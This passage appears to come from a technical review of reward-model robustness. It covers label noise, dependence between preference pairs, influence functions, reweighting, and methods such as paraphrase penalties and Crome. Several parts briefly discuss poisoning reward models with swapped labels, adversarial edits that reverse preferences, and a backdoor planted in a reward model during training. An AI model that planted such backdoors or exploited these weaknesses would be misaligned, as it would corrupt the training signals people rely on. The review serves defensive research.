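We would also see nearly balanced changes like these between two models trained on the same clean data. Each training run starts with different random values in the new output layer and reads the pairs in a different order, so two responses with similar scores can be ranked either way. Corruption would explain most of the 11.3% if two clean DeBERTa models disagreed on 2% of pairs, but not if they disagreed on 9%. Wu trained five clean models, which is enough to calculate this disagreement, but doesn't report it.

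The other measures need the same baseline. For the absolute confidence drop, only the amount above the clean-to-clean value counts as an effect of corrupting the labels. The signed drop averages out towards zero over many clean retrainings, but any single retraining can shift it.

A large test set doesn't solve this problem. With 8,552 pairs, a paired effect size of about 0.02 is statistically significant. A significant result shows only that one corrupted model differs from one clean model, and two clean models could easily differ by that much. To attribute the difference to the labels, the experimenter has to treat the training run as the unit of analysis and test whether corrupted runs differ from clean runs by more than clean runs differ from each other.

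A permutation test on three clean and three corrupted runs can't give a p-value below 0.05, because there are only 20 ways to divide the six models into two groups of three. With five of each, there are 252 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.004. The corrupted runs should also differ in which labels are swapped, since some selections could do more damage than others.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses the same starting parameters and the same order of training pairs for the noisy and noiseless runs at each model size. This removes two sources of chance and makes small effects easier to see. Repeated runs are still needed, because training can magnify tiny differences and a single matched comparison doesn't show how much the result would vary with another seed.

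### Tolerance of noise or failure to reveal it

Stable accuracy can be a good sign, because in theory randomly swapping fewer than half of the labels preserves the order of the answers. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model needs only this order. A developer with plenty of data and a random 10% error rate can therefore expect to lose little when picking the best of several answers. Fitting a new temperature on clean pairs can also restore much of the lost confidence, because it can undo shrinkage that all margins share.

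Wu interprets the results to mean that accuracy hides the corruption, but the paper's own tests only partly support this. McNemar's test compares how many rankings went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. Without using margins, it detected the corruption in 64% of comparisons at 10% corruption and in all of them from 20% upwards. But the test needs a clean model for comparison, which a developer with only one model and one dataset doesn't have. The mean margin wouldn't help such a developer either, because a small margin could equally be due to hard pairs, a short training run or a different score scale.

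Wu's test labels were clean, but in practice the same annotators usually label both the training and the test pairs. Random errors in the test labels lower the measured accuracy further. With 30% of training labels swapped, DeBERTa's accuracy was about 61.5%. Swapping 30% of the test labels as well would reduce the measured accuracy to about 55%. The developer would see the poor result but might blame the difficulty of the task.

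Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a model that has learned them scores well when the test labels contain the same errors. Xu and colleagues' model, trained on HH_Golden with 30% of labels swapped, was right on 73% of clean test pairs. If the test labels had been swapped by the same rule, it might have scored close to 100%. Wu cites a real case, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that affected the choice of preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. People found it months after the dataset's release, by inspecting the data by hand.

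## How confidence in one pair depends on other pairs

Swapping or removing some training pairs can change a reward model's confidence in the unchanged pairs, for two reasons. Scalar and DPO models give each answer a single score, so changing one answer's score affects every pair that contains it. A model also calculates all its scores with the same parameters, so training on a question about eggs can shift the scores of answers about tax law. Only the second reason applies to a judge that reads both answers together, because it doesn't have to give either answer a fixed score.

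### Two probabilities fix a third

Suppose a prompt has three answers, A, B and C. The margin of A over C is the sum of two other margins:

$$r_A - r_C = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C).$$

Because a margin is the logarithm of the odds, adding margins means multiplying odds. Write $p_{AB}$ for the probability that A beats B. Then

$$\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} = \frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} \cdot \frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}.$$

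If A beats B with odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 2 to 1, then A beats C with odds of 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. This holds even if nobody has compared A with C.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, work out how fast $p_{AC}$ changes when $p_{AB}$ changes and $p_{BC}$ stays the same. Their formula simplifies to

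$$\frac{\partial p_{AC}}{\partial p_{AB}} = \frac{p_{AC}(1-p_{AC})}{p_{AB}(1-p_{AB})}.$$

This derivative is the slope of the logistic function at the A–C margin divided by its slope at the A–B margin. The numerator is never more than 0.25, but the denominator approaches zero as $p_{AB}$ approaches 0 or 1. If we set $p_{BC}$ to $1-p_{AB}$, $p_{AC}$ stays at 0.5 and the derivative grows without limit as $p_{AB}$ approaches 1. It is about 25 when $p_{AB}$ is 0.99, 250 at 0.999 and 2,500 at 0.9999. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the derivative also has no upper limit in any model where the probability is a smooth, symmetric, increasing function of the difference in scores.

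The derivative is large only when $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both extreme, in opposite directions. It can exceed 10 only if $p_{BC}$ is below 0.09 or above 0.91. In the first case, A and C are both strongly preferred to B, and the model's preference between A and C depends on how strong each of those preferences is. This is like ranking two chess grandmasters by their results against a beginner.

### The same example in probabilities and in log-odds

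In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, a dataset has A beating B in 99% of their comparisons and B beating C in 2% of theirs. Two reward models learn slightly different probabilities that A beats B, each within 1% of the dataset's figure.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, A over B | 0.9999 | 0.9801 | 0.02 |
| Probability, B over C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Probability, A over C | 0.995 | 0.501 | 0.49 |
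| Margin, A over B | 9.21 | 3.90 | 5.31 |
| Margin, B over C | −3.89 | −3.89 | 0 |
| Margin, A over C | 5.32 | 0.01 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 0.96 for Model 1's probability of A over C, but the formula gives 0.995, as do the slides by Xu and Kankanhalli.)

A difference of 0.02 in one probability becomes a difference of 0.49 in another. This amplification comes entirely from measuring in probabilities, because the margins, or log-odds, differ by 5.31 in both rows. The two models differ substantially even where the probabilities are only 0.02 apart, since B's chance of beating A is 1 in 10,000 in Model 1 and about 1 in 50 in Model 2.

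The example still points to a real difficulty in estimating the size of a margin when the preference is extreme. When $N$ labels favour one answer with probability $p$, the standard error of the estimated margin is roughly $1/\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$. This is about five times as large at $p = 0.99$ as at $p = 0.5$, because almost all the information comes from the few labels that favour the other answer.

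Suppose 1,000 people compare A with B, another 1,000 compare B with C, and the results match the dataset's figures. The implied probability that A beats C is 0.67, with a 95% range from 0.49 to 0.81. If 1,000 people compared A with C directly and 67% preferred A, the range would be 0.64 to 0.70. Collecting some direct comparisons between good answers would therefore reduce the uncertainty.

As other remedies, Xu and Kankanhalli suggest weakening the extreme preferences or collecting rankings of three or more answers. They prove that the probability of a whole ranking is highly sensitive over a smaller range of cases than the probability of a pair. This result is of limited help because, with the same scores, the ranking model implies exactly the same probabilities for pairs, and therefore the same dependence between them. Rankings could still help, because someone who ranks all three answers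 has compared A with C.

### Evidence from trained models

To see whether language models behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. One preference held in 99% of examples. They varied how often a second preference held, from 0% to 100% in five-point steps, and left the third pair out of the data. They asked each model 200 times which of two animals it preferred.

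According to the formula, the third probability should jump from 0 to 0.84 between the first two datasets and then rise slowly towards 1. The trained models did show abrupt shifts, but not always where the formula predicts. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the models' existing biases and difficulties in training caused the mismatch. When the first probability was 50% instead of 99%, the third changed roughly in proportion to the second, as the formula predicts.

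They also counted extreme probabilities in two existing reward models, using 8,552 test pairs from HH-RLHF. Preference confidence was below 0.1 or at least 0.9 in 57% of pairs for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and in 18% for a small OpenAssistant model. The Nemotron figure is partly due to the scale of its scores. When Nemotron gave one answer at least a 90% chance of being preferred, it agreed with the human label only 69% of the time, so fitting a temperature would make many of these probabilities less extreme.

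In one last test, a user asks which poison would make someone ill without killing them. The Nemotron model gave the reply "Why do you want to know this?" a 95% chance of beating a short, mildly harmful answer. When Xu and Kankanhalli added "I'm not sure I want to tell you." to the reply, its chance fell to 44%. Against a longer and more harmful answer, the same edit lowered the reply's chance only from 99.9% to 98.2%.

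The margin fell by about 3.3 in both comparisons, but confidence changed little in the comparison with the more harmful answer because it was saturated. An experimenter who tests an edit only on pairs with an obviously bad rejected answer could therefore miss a large change in score.

### Estimating a training pair's effect without retraining

Many datasets have only two answers to each prompt, so they contain no chains of three answers. Training pairs still affect one another through the model's shared parameters, but no simple formula links their probabilities. Retraining the model once for every pair would show these effects but would take an enormous amount of computation. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, estimate the effects from a single trained model.

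The idea is to give training pair $i$ slightly more weight in the loss and calculate how the best-fitting parameters would move. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply this to reward models. The effect of the extra weight on the loss $L_{\text{val}}$ over a set of validation pairs is

$$\mathcal{I}_i = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i.$$

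The gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ gives the rate at which the pair's own loss changes with each parameter. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it describes how quickly that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. A positive $\mathcal{I}_i$ means more weight on the pair would raise the validation loss, so the pair is harmful.

We can use the same method for confidence. Swapping the label of pair $i$ changes the gradient of its loss by exactly $\nabla m_i$, the gradient of its margin. With $n$ training pairs, the confidence $p_t$ in test pair $t$ therefore changes by about

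$$\Delta p_t \approx -\frac{1}{n}\; p_t(1-p_t)\; \nabla m_t^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla m_i.$$

Confidence in a test pair falls most when the model scores its two responses almost equally and its margin depends on the same parameters as the training pair's. Removing the training pair has $1-p_i$ times the effect of swapping its label, where $p_i$ is the model's confidence in the training pair. At a confidence of 0.95, removal has a twentieth of the effect of a swap. Deleting clear-cut pairs may therefore change the model very little, even though mislabeling the same pairs damages it substantially.

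The Hessian makes influence hard to calculate because it is so large. Min and colleagues studied a reward model built on Llama-3-8B with 42 million trainable parameters, so its Hessian has nearly two quadrillion entries. They replaced the inverse with an approximation that needs only products of gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, the compression takes about 11 hours and the influence calculation takes another minute and a half.

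To test the method, they swapped 6.6% of 15,000 training labels so that the longer answer won, then tried to find the swapped pairs by measuring each pair's influence on a validation set of good, concise answers. A randomly chosen swapped pair had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen untouched one 80% of the time. For labels swapped to favour flattering answers, the figure was 71%. When they applied the method to the original human labels, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

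These results show that influence scores are useful for sorting pairs. They don't show that the estimated changes are the right size, because Min and colleagues couldn't compute exact influence for a model this large. The results also depend on the choice of validation pairs. With pairs from HelpSteer2, a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) checked their estimates in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* by training a 1-billion-parameter model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, removing the 10% of pairs scored as most harmful, and training again. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, which isn't statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

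Removing pairs that seemed helpful had a much larger effect, especially when they were chosen with a simpler method than influence functions. Removing the 30% of pairs whose gradients best matched those of the validation pairs, without using a Hessian, reduced accuracy to chance. Removing the 30% that influence functions rated most helpful left accuracy at about 56%. The experiment is small, but it is a reason to retrain before trusting an influence estimate.

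### Susceptibilities and reweighting

Influence functions track how one best-fitting set of parameters would move. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, use many sets instead. Starting from a trained reward model, they take further training steps with added random noise, which produces a cloud of slightly different models that all fit the data reasonably well. For each model in the cloud they record the loss on every training pair and on parts of a benchmark. The susceptibility of a benchmark loss $\phi$ to a training pair $z$ is

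$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\,\text{Cov}\,[\phi,\; \ell_z - L],$$

where $\ell_z$ is the loss on the pair and $L$ is the average training loss.

Giving a pair more weight favours the models in the cloud that have a low loss on it. If those models also tend to do well on the benchmark, the average benchmark loss falls. Suppose three models have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on a pair, benchmark losses of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the same average training loss. The covariance is 0.013, so the susceptibility is −0.013, and extra weight on this pair should lower the benchmark loss. To study one test pair, an experimenter could use the confidence in that pair as $\phi$.

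Wang and colleagues then run the calculation backwards. They choose how they want the benchmark losses to change and solve for the smallest adjustments $s_z$ to the training weights that should produce that change. Each pair's new weight is

$$\rho_z = 1 + \alpha s_z,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. If a weight comes out negative, they swap the pair's label and use the weight's absolute value.

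They used this method to make a reward model less dependent on length and formatting. They trained the model, built on Gemma 2 9B, on 74,508 Skywork preference pairs. RM-Bench comparisons are easy when the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted, hard when the worse answer is, and normal when the two answers match in style. They aimed to raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on the others. The table shows average accuracy (%) over five training runs.

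| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| New weights | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |

The accuracy gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from 45 points to 17. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the model became less dependent on style without becoming better at judging content. Accuracy on hard chat comparisons rose from 30% to 66%, but accuracy on hard code comparisons stayed at 29%.

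As a side effect, the new weights lowered accuracy on easy comparisons from 96% to 52% for safe requests that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen answer was more than twice as long. Their method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and swapped the labels of 27% of them. When they reset the weights of just these pairs to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13, and the gain on hard comparisons remained. This is good evidence that pairs depend on each other, because changing the weights of under 3% of the training pairs had a large and predictable effect on test pairs of the same kind.

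A pair's effect appears to depend on both the data and the model. Weights calculated on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2-billion version and 13.6 on the 27-billion version, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

The theory covers small changes in the weights, but the changes here were not small. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the shifts they aimed for were about as large as the losses themselves, so the susceptibilities showed which way to change the weights but did not predict the result. They also used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings, so they had no fully independent test. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips.

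### Two votes on Chatbot Arena

One example of dependence between comparisons comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models. People put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with one score for each language model. The Bradley-Terry model is much simpler than a reward model because it involves no neural network and ignores the text of the answers.

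In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. In a dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough to make two versions of GPT-4 trade places at the top. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model, so neither vote compared the two versions with each other.

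They found the votes with influence functions, which are easy to calculate here because the model has so few parameters. A vote's influence is proportional to the gap between the outcome and the fitted probability. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss has nine times the influence of a win. (The printed formula has an extra factor of $p(1-p)$, which appears to be a mistake. It doesn't affect the finding, because Huang and colleagues refitted the ranking without the two votes.)

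The result depends on a near tie. Suppose one of the GPT-4 versions had 5,000 votes, with an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.2, and the other scores stayed fixed. Removing two losses in matches it had a 90% chance of winning would raise its score by about 0.002 and its probability of beating an equal rival by less than 0.0005. The order at the top can therefore change even when the probabilities barely change. Huang and colleagues also removed all the votes involving the runner-up, which widened the gap at the top, and then had to drop 38 votes to change the leader.

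They also chose the two votes for maximum effect. When they removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. The finding is therefore a reason not to read too much into first place. It doesn't show that removing two training pairs would noticeably change a neural reward model's confidence.

### Which pairs the dataset contains

If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, any set of comparisons that links all the answers leads to the same margins, given enough labels. Otherwise, no set of scores can match every preference rate, and the fitted scores depend most on the pairs sampled most often.

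Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and A to C only 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model can't match all three, because the first two imply 94% for A over C. The table shows the best fit for three ways of sampling the pairs, with unlimited labels.

| How often people compare A with C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
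| As often as each other pair | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Ten times as often as each other pair | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| What people prefer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Nobody's opinion differs between the rows and no label is wrong, yet confidence in A over B ranges from 0.56 to 0.80.

Sampling can even determine the ranking. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes three equally large groups of people, each with one firm preference and no opinion on the other pairs. One group prefers the second answer to the first, another prefers the first to the third, and the last prefers the third to the second. Across all three groups, each of these preferences has a two-thirds majority, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

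If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives every answer the same score. If the dataset leaves out comparisons between the first and third answers, the fit gives the third an 80% chance of beating the first, although two thirds of people prefer the first. Leaving out a different pair gives a different answer the highest score.

Munos and colleagues argue that a model which takes both answers as input and outputs a preference directly "essentially" doesn't depend on how the training pairs were sampled. Such a model can represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) because it doesn't give each answer a single score. But their argument assumes unlimited data. A model trained on a limited set of pairs still uses the same parameters for all of them, and can still be wrong about kinds of pairs it has rarely seen.

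For scalar reward models, the sampling usually depends on which language models wrote the answers. Adding pairs from a newer policy can therefore change confidence in old pairs even if every new label is right. Removing pairs, such as all those that look mislabelled, can also change confidence in the remaining pairs, because it changes the mix of comparisons as well as the labels. A useful control is to remove the same number of pairs with the same mix of prompts and answer sources, chosen without regard to their labels.

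## Whether steadier confidence gives better-trained language models

Steadier confidence in a reward model matters mainly if it leads to better answers from language models. Researchers have looked for this link by checking whether drops in confidence predict how well policies train, and by building steadier reward models and comparing the answers those models select.

### Predicting how well a policy trains

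Zang and colleagues chose ten of the reward models they had audited, five with low risk (small confidence drops on chat pairs) and five with high risk. They used each one to train two policies with PPO, both starting from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. They trained one policy on ordinary chat prompts and the other on prompts with typing errors, stray links and similar noise, along with instructions to write in the styles the audit had tested.

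GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers to 100 prompts, with instructions to judge only logic, accuracy and depth. The win rate of the policy trained with perturbations measures how well it performed against the policy trained without them.

The rank correlation between a reward model's risk and this win rate was −0.881, so larger drops in confidence tended to accompany lower win rates. The correlation for the change in ranking accuracy was only −0.261 (p = 0.467). Zang and colleagues conclude that the confidence measure is "far more effective and predictive".

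Ten models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. The 95% interval is roughly −0.97 to −0.56 for confidence and −0.76 to 0.44 for accuracy. If we treat the two correlations as independent, the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.04.

The choice of models also favours confidence over accuracy. Picking models from both ends of the risk scale spreads out the confidence results but not necessarily the accuracy results, and a wider spread strengthens a correlation. If the ten models were the top and bottom five of the 26, and both measures are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of −0.88 among the ten corresponds to about −0.78 among all 26. If every low-risk model had beaten every high-risk one, and the order within each group were random, the correlation would still have averaged −0.76. Most of the result could therefore come from a single difference between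 the two groups.

That difference might be size. The published chat results list models roughly in order from few significant drops to many. The first five have 13 to 72 billion parameters, and the last five have 7 or 8 billion. If these were the ten models, larger reward models may simply be both steadier and better at guiding training.

Training also used the same kinds of perturbations as the audit, and the training prompts came from the same small set of chat data. The result is therefore good evidence that a weakness found in an audit carries over to training under the same conditions, but weaker evidence about other prompts or other kinds of noise.

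The most serious limitation is that the win rate compares each policy only with its own twin. A reward model that gave every response the same score would teach neither policy anything, so the two would stay equally good and the reward model would look perfectly robust. A more useful experiment would train one ordinary policy with each of a random sample of reward models, have people compare the policies with one another, and check whether drops in confidence predict the outcome better than ordinary ranking accuracy does.

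### Penalizing score differences between paraphrases

If steadiness matters, making a reward model steadier should improve the answers it selects. Wu and colleagues tested this with a reward model built on a fine-tuned Llama 3. They trained it on HelpSteer2 to predict people's ratings of single answers, rather than with the Bradley-Terry loss. For each answer $y$ with rating $s$, Llama 3 70B wrote a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, and training minimized

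$$\bigl(r(x,y)-s\bigr)^2 + \alpha\,\bigl(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\bigr)^2.$$

The first term pulls the score towards the rating. The second penalizes any difference between the scores of the answer and its paraphrase, and $\alpha$, usually 10, sets the strength of the penalty.

The paraphrases are also extra training data, which might help by itself. To check this, Wu and colleagues trained another model by data augmentation, which treats each paraphrase as one more answer with the same rating:

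$$\bigl(r(x,y)-s\bigr)^2 + \bigl(r(x,\tilde{y})-s\bigr)^2.$$

The table shows ranking accuracy (%) on the original RewardBench pairs and then on the edited pairs in reWordBench.

| Pairs | Standard | Data augmentation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6, 78.3 | 93.0, 80.8 | 90.5, 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6, 54.1 | 67.5, 54.6 | 66.4, 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6, 75.3 | 79.8, 72.6 | 78.9, 73.1 |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6, 65.9 | 85.2, 67.0 | 84.9, 69.1 |

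The model with the penalty lost the least accuracy in every category. On hard chat pairs, the loss fell from 16.6 points to 8.7, but slightly more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original pairs rather than higher accuracy on the edited ones. On safety pairs, the penalty lowered accuracy on both the original and edited pairs, and the loss shrank only because accuracy on the original pairs fell further.

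Wu and colleagues suggest that safety did not benefit because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. As they acknowledge, it has no explicit mathematics or code examples either, yet accuracy on edited pairs rose in those areas.

The benefits extended well beyond paraphrasing. For all the other edits together, the loss on chat pairs fell from 15.9 points to 8.3. A stronger penalty also gave more protection against the edit that copies the chosen answer into the prompt, which looks nothing like a paraphrase. Oddly, the loss from paraphrasing hardly changed on hard chat pairs (6.6 points before and 6.4 after), possibly because the answers in these pairs differ subtly, so some paraphrases may change which is better.

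### Why stability can cost accuracy

Losing accuracy on the original pairs isn't necessarily bad. A reward model can score well on a benchmark by relying on accidental patterns, such as the answer formats in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, and it will lose some accuracy when it stops using them. Wang and colleagues' reweighting had a similar effect, lowering accuracy when style pointed to the better answer and raising it when style was misleading.

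Some of the loss may be real, though. People may have rated an answer low partly because it was clumsily written, but the penalty trains the reward model to give it the same score as a tidied-up paraphrase, so the model could learn to ignore writing quality that people care about.

New human comparisons could distinguish between the two explanations if the chosen and rejected answers had the same mix of lengths, formats and other surface features. On those comparisons, a model that had only stopped using accidental patterns should do as well as the standard model, while one that had lost useful information would still do worse.

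### Answers selected by the steadier model

Wu and colleagues also generated 64 answers to each prompt and had the standard and penalized reward models each pick the best. Llama 3 70B, acting as judge, preferred the penalized model's picks in up to 59% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned a policy on each model's picks, and the one trained on the penalized model's picks again did better.

Language-model judges often favour longer answers, so a repeat of the comparison used only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The penalized model's picks won 58% of the time on one set of prompts and 57% on another, and the policy fine-tuned on its picks won 52%. Each figure comes from 100 to 250 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 6 to 10 points. The first two results are encouraging, but the third is indistinguishable from a tie.

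The judge was also the model that wrote the training paraphrases, so it might favour a reward model trained on its own wording. Human judges, or a judge from another model family, would make the result more convincing.

### Crome

The penalty trains a reward model only to ignore differences, while Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, also trains it to respond to them. Gemini 2.0 Flash first identifies the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, then rewrites answers to improve or damage one quality at a time. The better version becomes the chosen answer in a new preference pair.

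The other new pairs come from attaching an unrelated question to two existing answers. If the question is how to boil an egg and both answers are about tax law, neither is any use, so the label is a tie. One answer may still be longer or better formatted than the other, and the tie label trains the model not to reward that by itself. The loss for such a pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\log\sigma(m)+\log\sigma(-m)\bigr],$$

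which is smallest when the margin is zero. (The printed formula for the total loss has a minus sign in front of this term, which would reward enormous margins on ties. This is presumably a misprint.) Before training, Srivastava and colleagues keep only the new pairs on which a standard reward model is wrong or uncertain.

They trained reward models on UltraFeedback and compared Crome with standard training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. They tested scalar Bradley-Terry models and pairwise models, which read both answers together. These are the accuracies (%) for models built on Gemma 2 9B:

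| Model | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, standard | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| Scalar, RRM | 74.8 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Scalar, Crome | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |
| Pairwise, standard | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Pairwise, Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

Unlike the paraphrase penalty, Crome raised average accuracy on both original and edited pairs. Accuracy fell slightly on UltraFeedback, the dataset the models trained on, which suggests that they relied less on patterns specific to it.

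Most of the scalar model's gain seems to be better judgement rather than greater stability. Its accuracy rose by 8.3 points on reWordBench and 6.3 points on RewardBench, so the gap between the two narrowed only from 17.7 points to 15.7. The pairwise model's gap narrowed more, from 21.3 points to 15.1. These gaps are only a rough guide, because the two averages don't weight the same pairs equally. Srivastava and colleagues also rebuilt reWordBench, with 23 edits, because its creators had not yet released it.

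Every version of Crome trained with artificial ties was more robust than a version trained only on improved and damaged answers. Ties with unrelated questions gave the best accuracy on RewardBench. Ties made by rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content, while keeping the rejected answer's style, worked best on reWordBench. The best kind of tie therefore depends on whether the developer cares more about original or edited pairs.

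Crome also improved best-of-N sampling. With 32 answers per prompt, GPT-4 rated the Crome model's choice better in 45% of cases, the standard model's choice better in 22%, and the rest as ties.

The results on harmful requests are less reassuring. With 32 answers to choose from, Crome selected one that complied with a harmful request 39.4% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the standard model. The two selected refusals of harmless requests about equally often. With only two answers to choose from, Crome's compliance rate was 32.2%. Choosing from more answers raised the compliance rate with every method, though the increase was smaller with Crome.

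### Correcting a finished model

Developers can also try to correct a reward model without retraining it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates the activations in one layer of a model into a long list of features (16,384 here), only a few of which are active at a time. The idea is that inputs altered to reverse a preference activate unusual features, which would make the alteration easier to spot and undo.

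A small classifier uses the differences between the two answers' features to predict whether an alteration has reversed the preference. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and pairs from Anthropic's HH data, its accuracy on paraphrases was 94.6%, compared with only 50.9% when it used raw activations instead. Accuracy with features fell to 72.5% when a different language model wrote the paraphrases, so the classifier had partly learned the first paraphraser's style.

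Even at the higher figure, the classifier could produce many false alarms. If one pair in a hundred were altered and the classifier were right 94.6% of the time on both altered and unaltered pairs, only about 15% of the pairs it flagged would be altered.

The study tests two kinds of correction. Feature steering suppresses the 200 features whose activity increases most in altered inputs. Residual correction leaves the activations alone and adds a learned adjustment to the score:

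$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x,y),$$

where $c$ is a weighted sum of the answer's normalized features plus a constant. Training chooses the weights so that altered pairs regain the right ranking by a margin of at least 1, and penalizes any adjustment to ordinary answers.

The table shows the percentage of altered pairs from the HH data in which each method restored the right ranking, and the percentage of ordinary pairs in which it preserved the right ranking. Before the correction, the Skywork model ranked every ordinary pair correctly and every altered pair wrongly.

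| Alteration and method | Altered pairs restored | Ordinary pairs preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, steering | 29.5 | 85.8 |
| Paraphrase, residual correction | 20.5 | 93.8 |
| Added remarks, steering | 25.2 | 83.9 |
| Added remarks, residual correction | 81.3 | 96.1 |

Residual correction works well against added remarks, and it restored 68.7% even when their wording was new to it. It left accuracy on RewardBench 2 almost unchanged. Neither method helps much with paraphrasing, which is the more ordinary kind of variation.

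A control experiment on another reward model casts further doubt on steering for paraphrases. Suppressing 200 randomly chosen features restored the rankings of 34.8% of the paraphrased pairs, compared with 35.4% for the selected features. Many of these pairs probably had margins just below zero, so almost any disturbance would restore some of them. The choice of features did matter for a backdoor planted in that model during training, where suppressing the selected features restored 95.1% of rankings and suppressing random ones restored 14.1%.

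### Steadier or merely less confident

All three interventions report rankings, not confidence drops. A developer who wants steadier confidence could easily be misled by the drops too, because shrinking every margin can also shrink the drops. Suppose a neutral edit and a harmful edit change the margin of one pair as follows:

| Model | Original margin | After neutral edit | After harmful edit | Drop, neutral | Drop, harmful |
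|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.0 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| All margins quartered | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Steadier | 2.0 | 1.8 | −1.0 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

The second model's drop under the neutral edit is less than half the standard model's, but not because of anything it learned. Fitting a temperature to each model would show this, because the second model's drops would return to 0.11 and 0.61, while the steadier model would keep its advantage.

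A temperature can't undo shrinkage that affects only some pairs, such as those where one answer is subtly better. Testing for this requires harmful edits as well.

The paraphrase penalty could cause shrinkage. Suppose a reward model can't separate an answer's quality from accidents of wording, and the wording adds noise with a variance of 5% of the variance in quality. The model can only multiply this noisy signal by some factor $k$. Write $V$ for the variance in quality and $N$ for that of the noise, and measure scores and ratings from their averages. If a paraphrase has the same quality but independent noise, the total loss is

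$$(k-1)^2V + k^2N + 2\alpha k^2N, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad k = \frac{V}{V+(1+2\alpha)N}.$$

With no penalty, $k$ is 0.95. With $\alpha = 10$, it is 0.49, which roughly halves every margin without changing any ranking. With data augmentation, the best $k$ is still 0.95. A more flexible model could reduce the penalty by learning to ignore the wording, which is what Wu and colleagues intended.

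The results show that the penalty did more than shrink the margins, at least outside safety, because uniform shrinkage can't raise accuracy on edited pairs or change which of 64 answers scores highest. The penalty may also have shrunk the margins, but that would not be visible in the published rankings. On safety, accuracy fell for both original and edited pairs, so there is no sign of a useful gain in stability.

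Crome's tie labels could also shrink margins. A tie has the same loss as a pair whose label is correct half the time, so ties would act as label noise for a model that couldn't detect that the question was unrelated. If half of its training pairs were ties, a confidence of 0.90 would fall to 0.70, the same drop as from randomly swapping a quarter of the labels. Crome's higher accuracy shows that shrinking margins can't be its only effect. Srivastava and colleagues could measure how much the shrinkage contributed by comparing fitted temperatures.

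Residual correction has the opposite risk. It trains the reward model towards a margin of at least 1 on altered pairs, so if a pair's margin was 0.2 before the alteration, the model could end up more confident about that pair than it was originally. Restoring the ranking is useful, but keeping confidence steady would mean returning the margin to 0.2.

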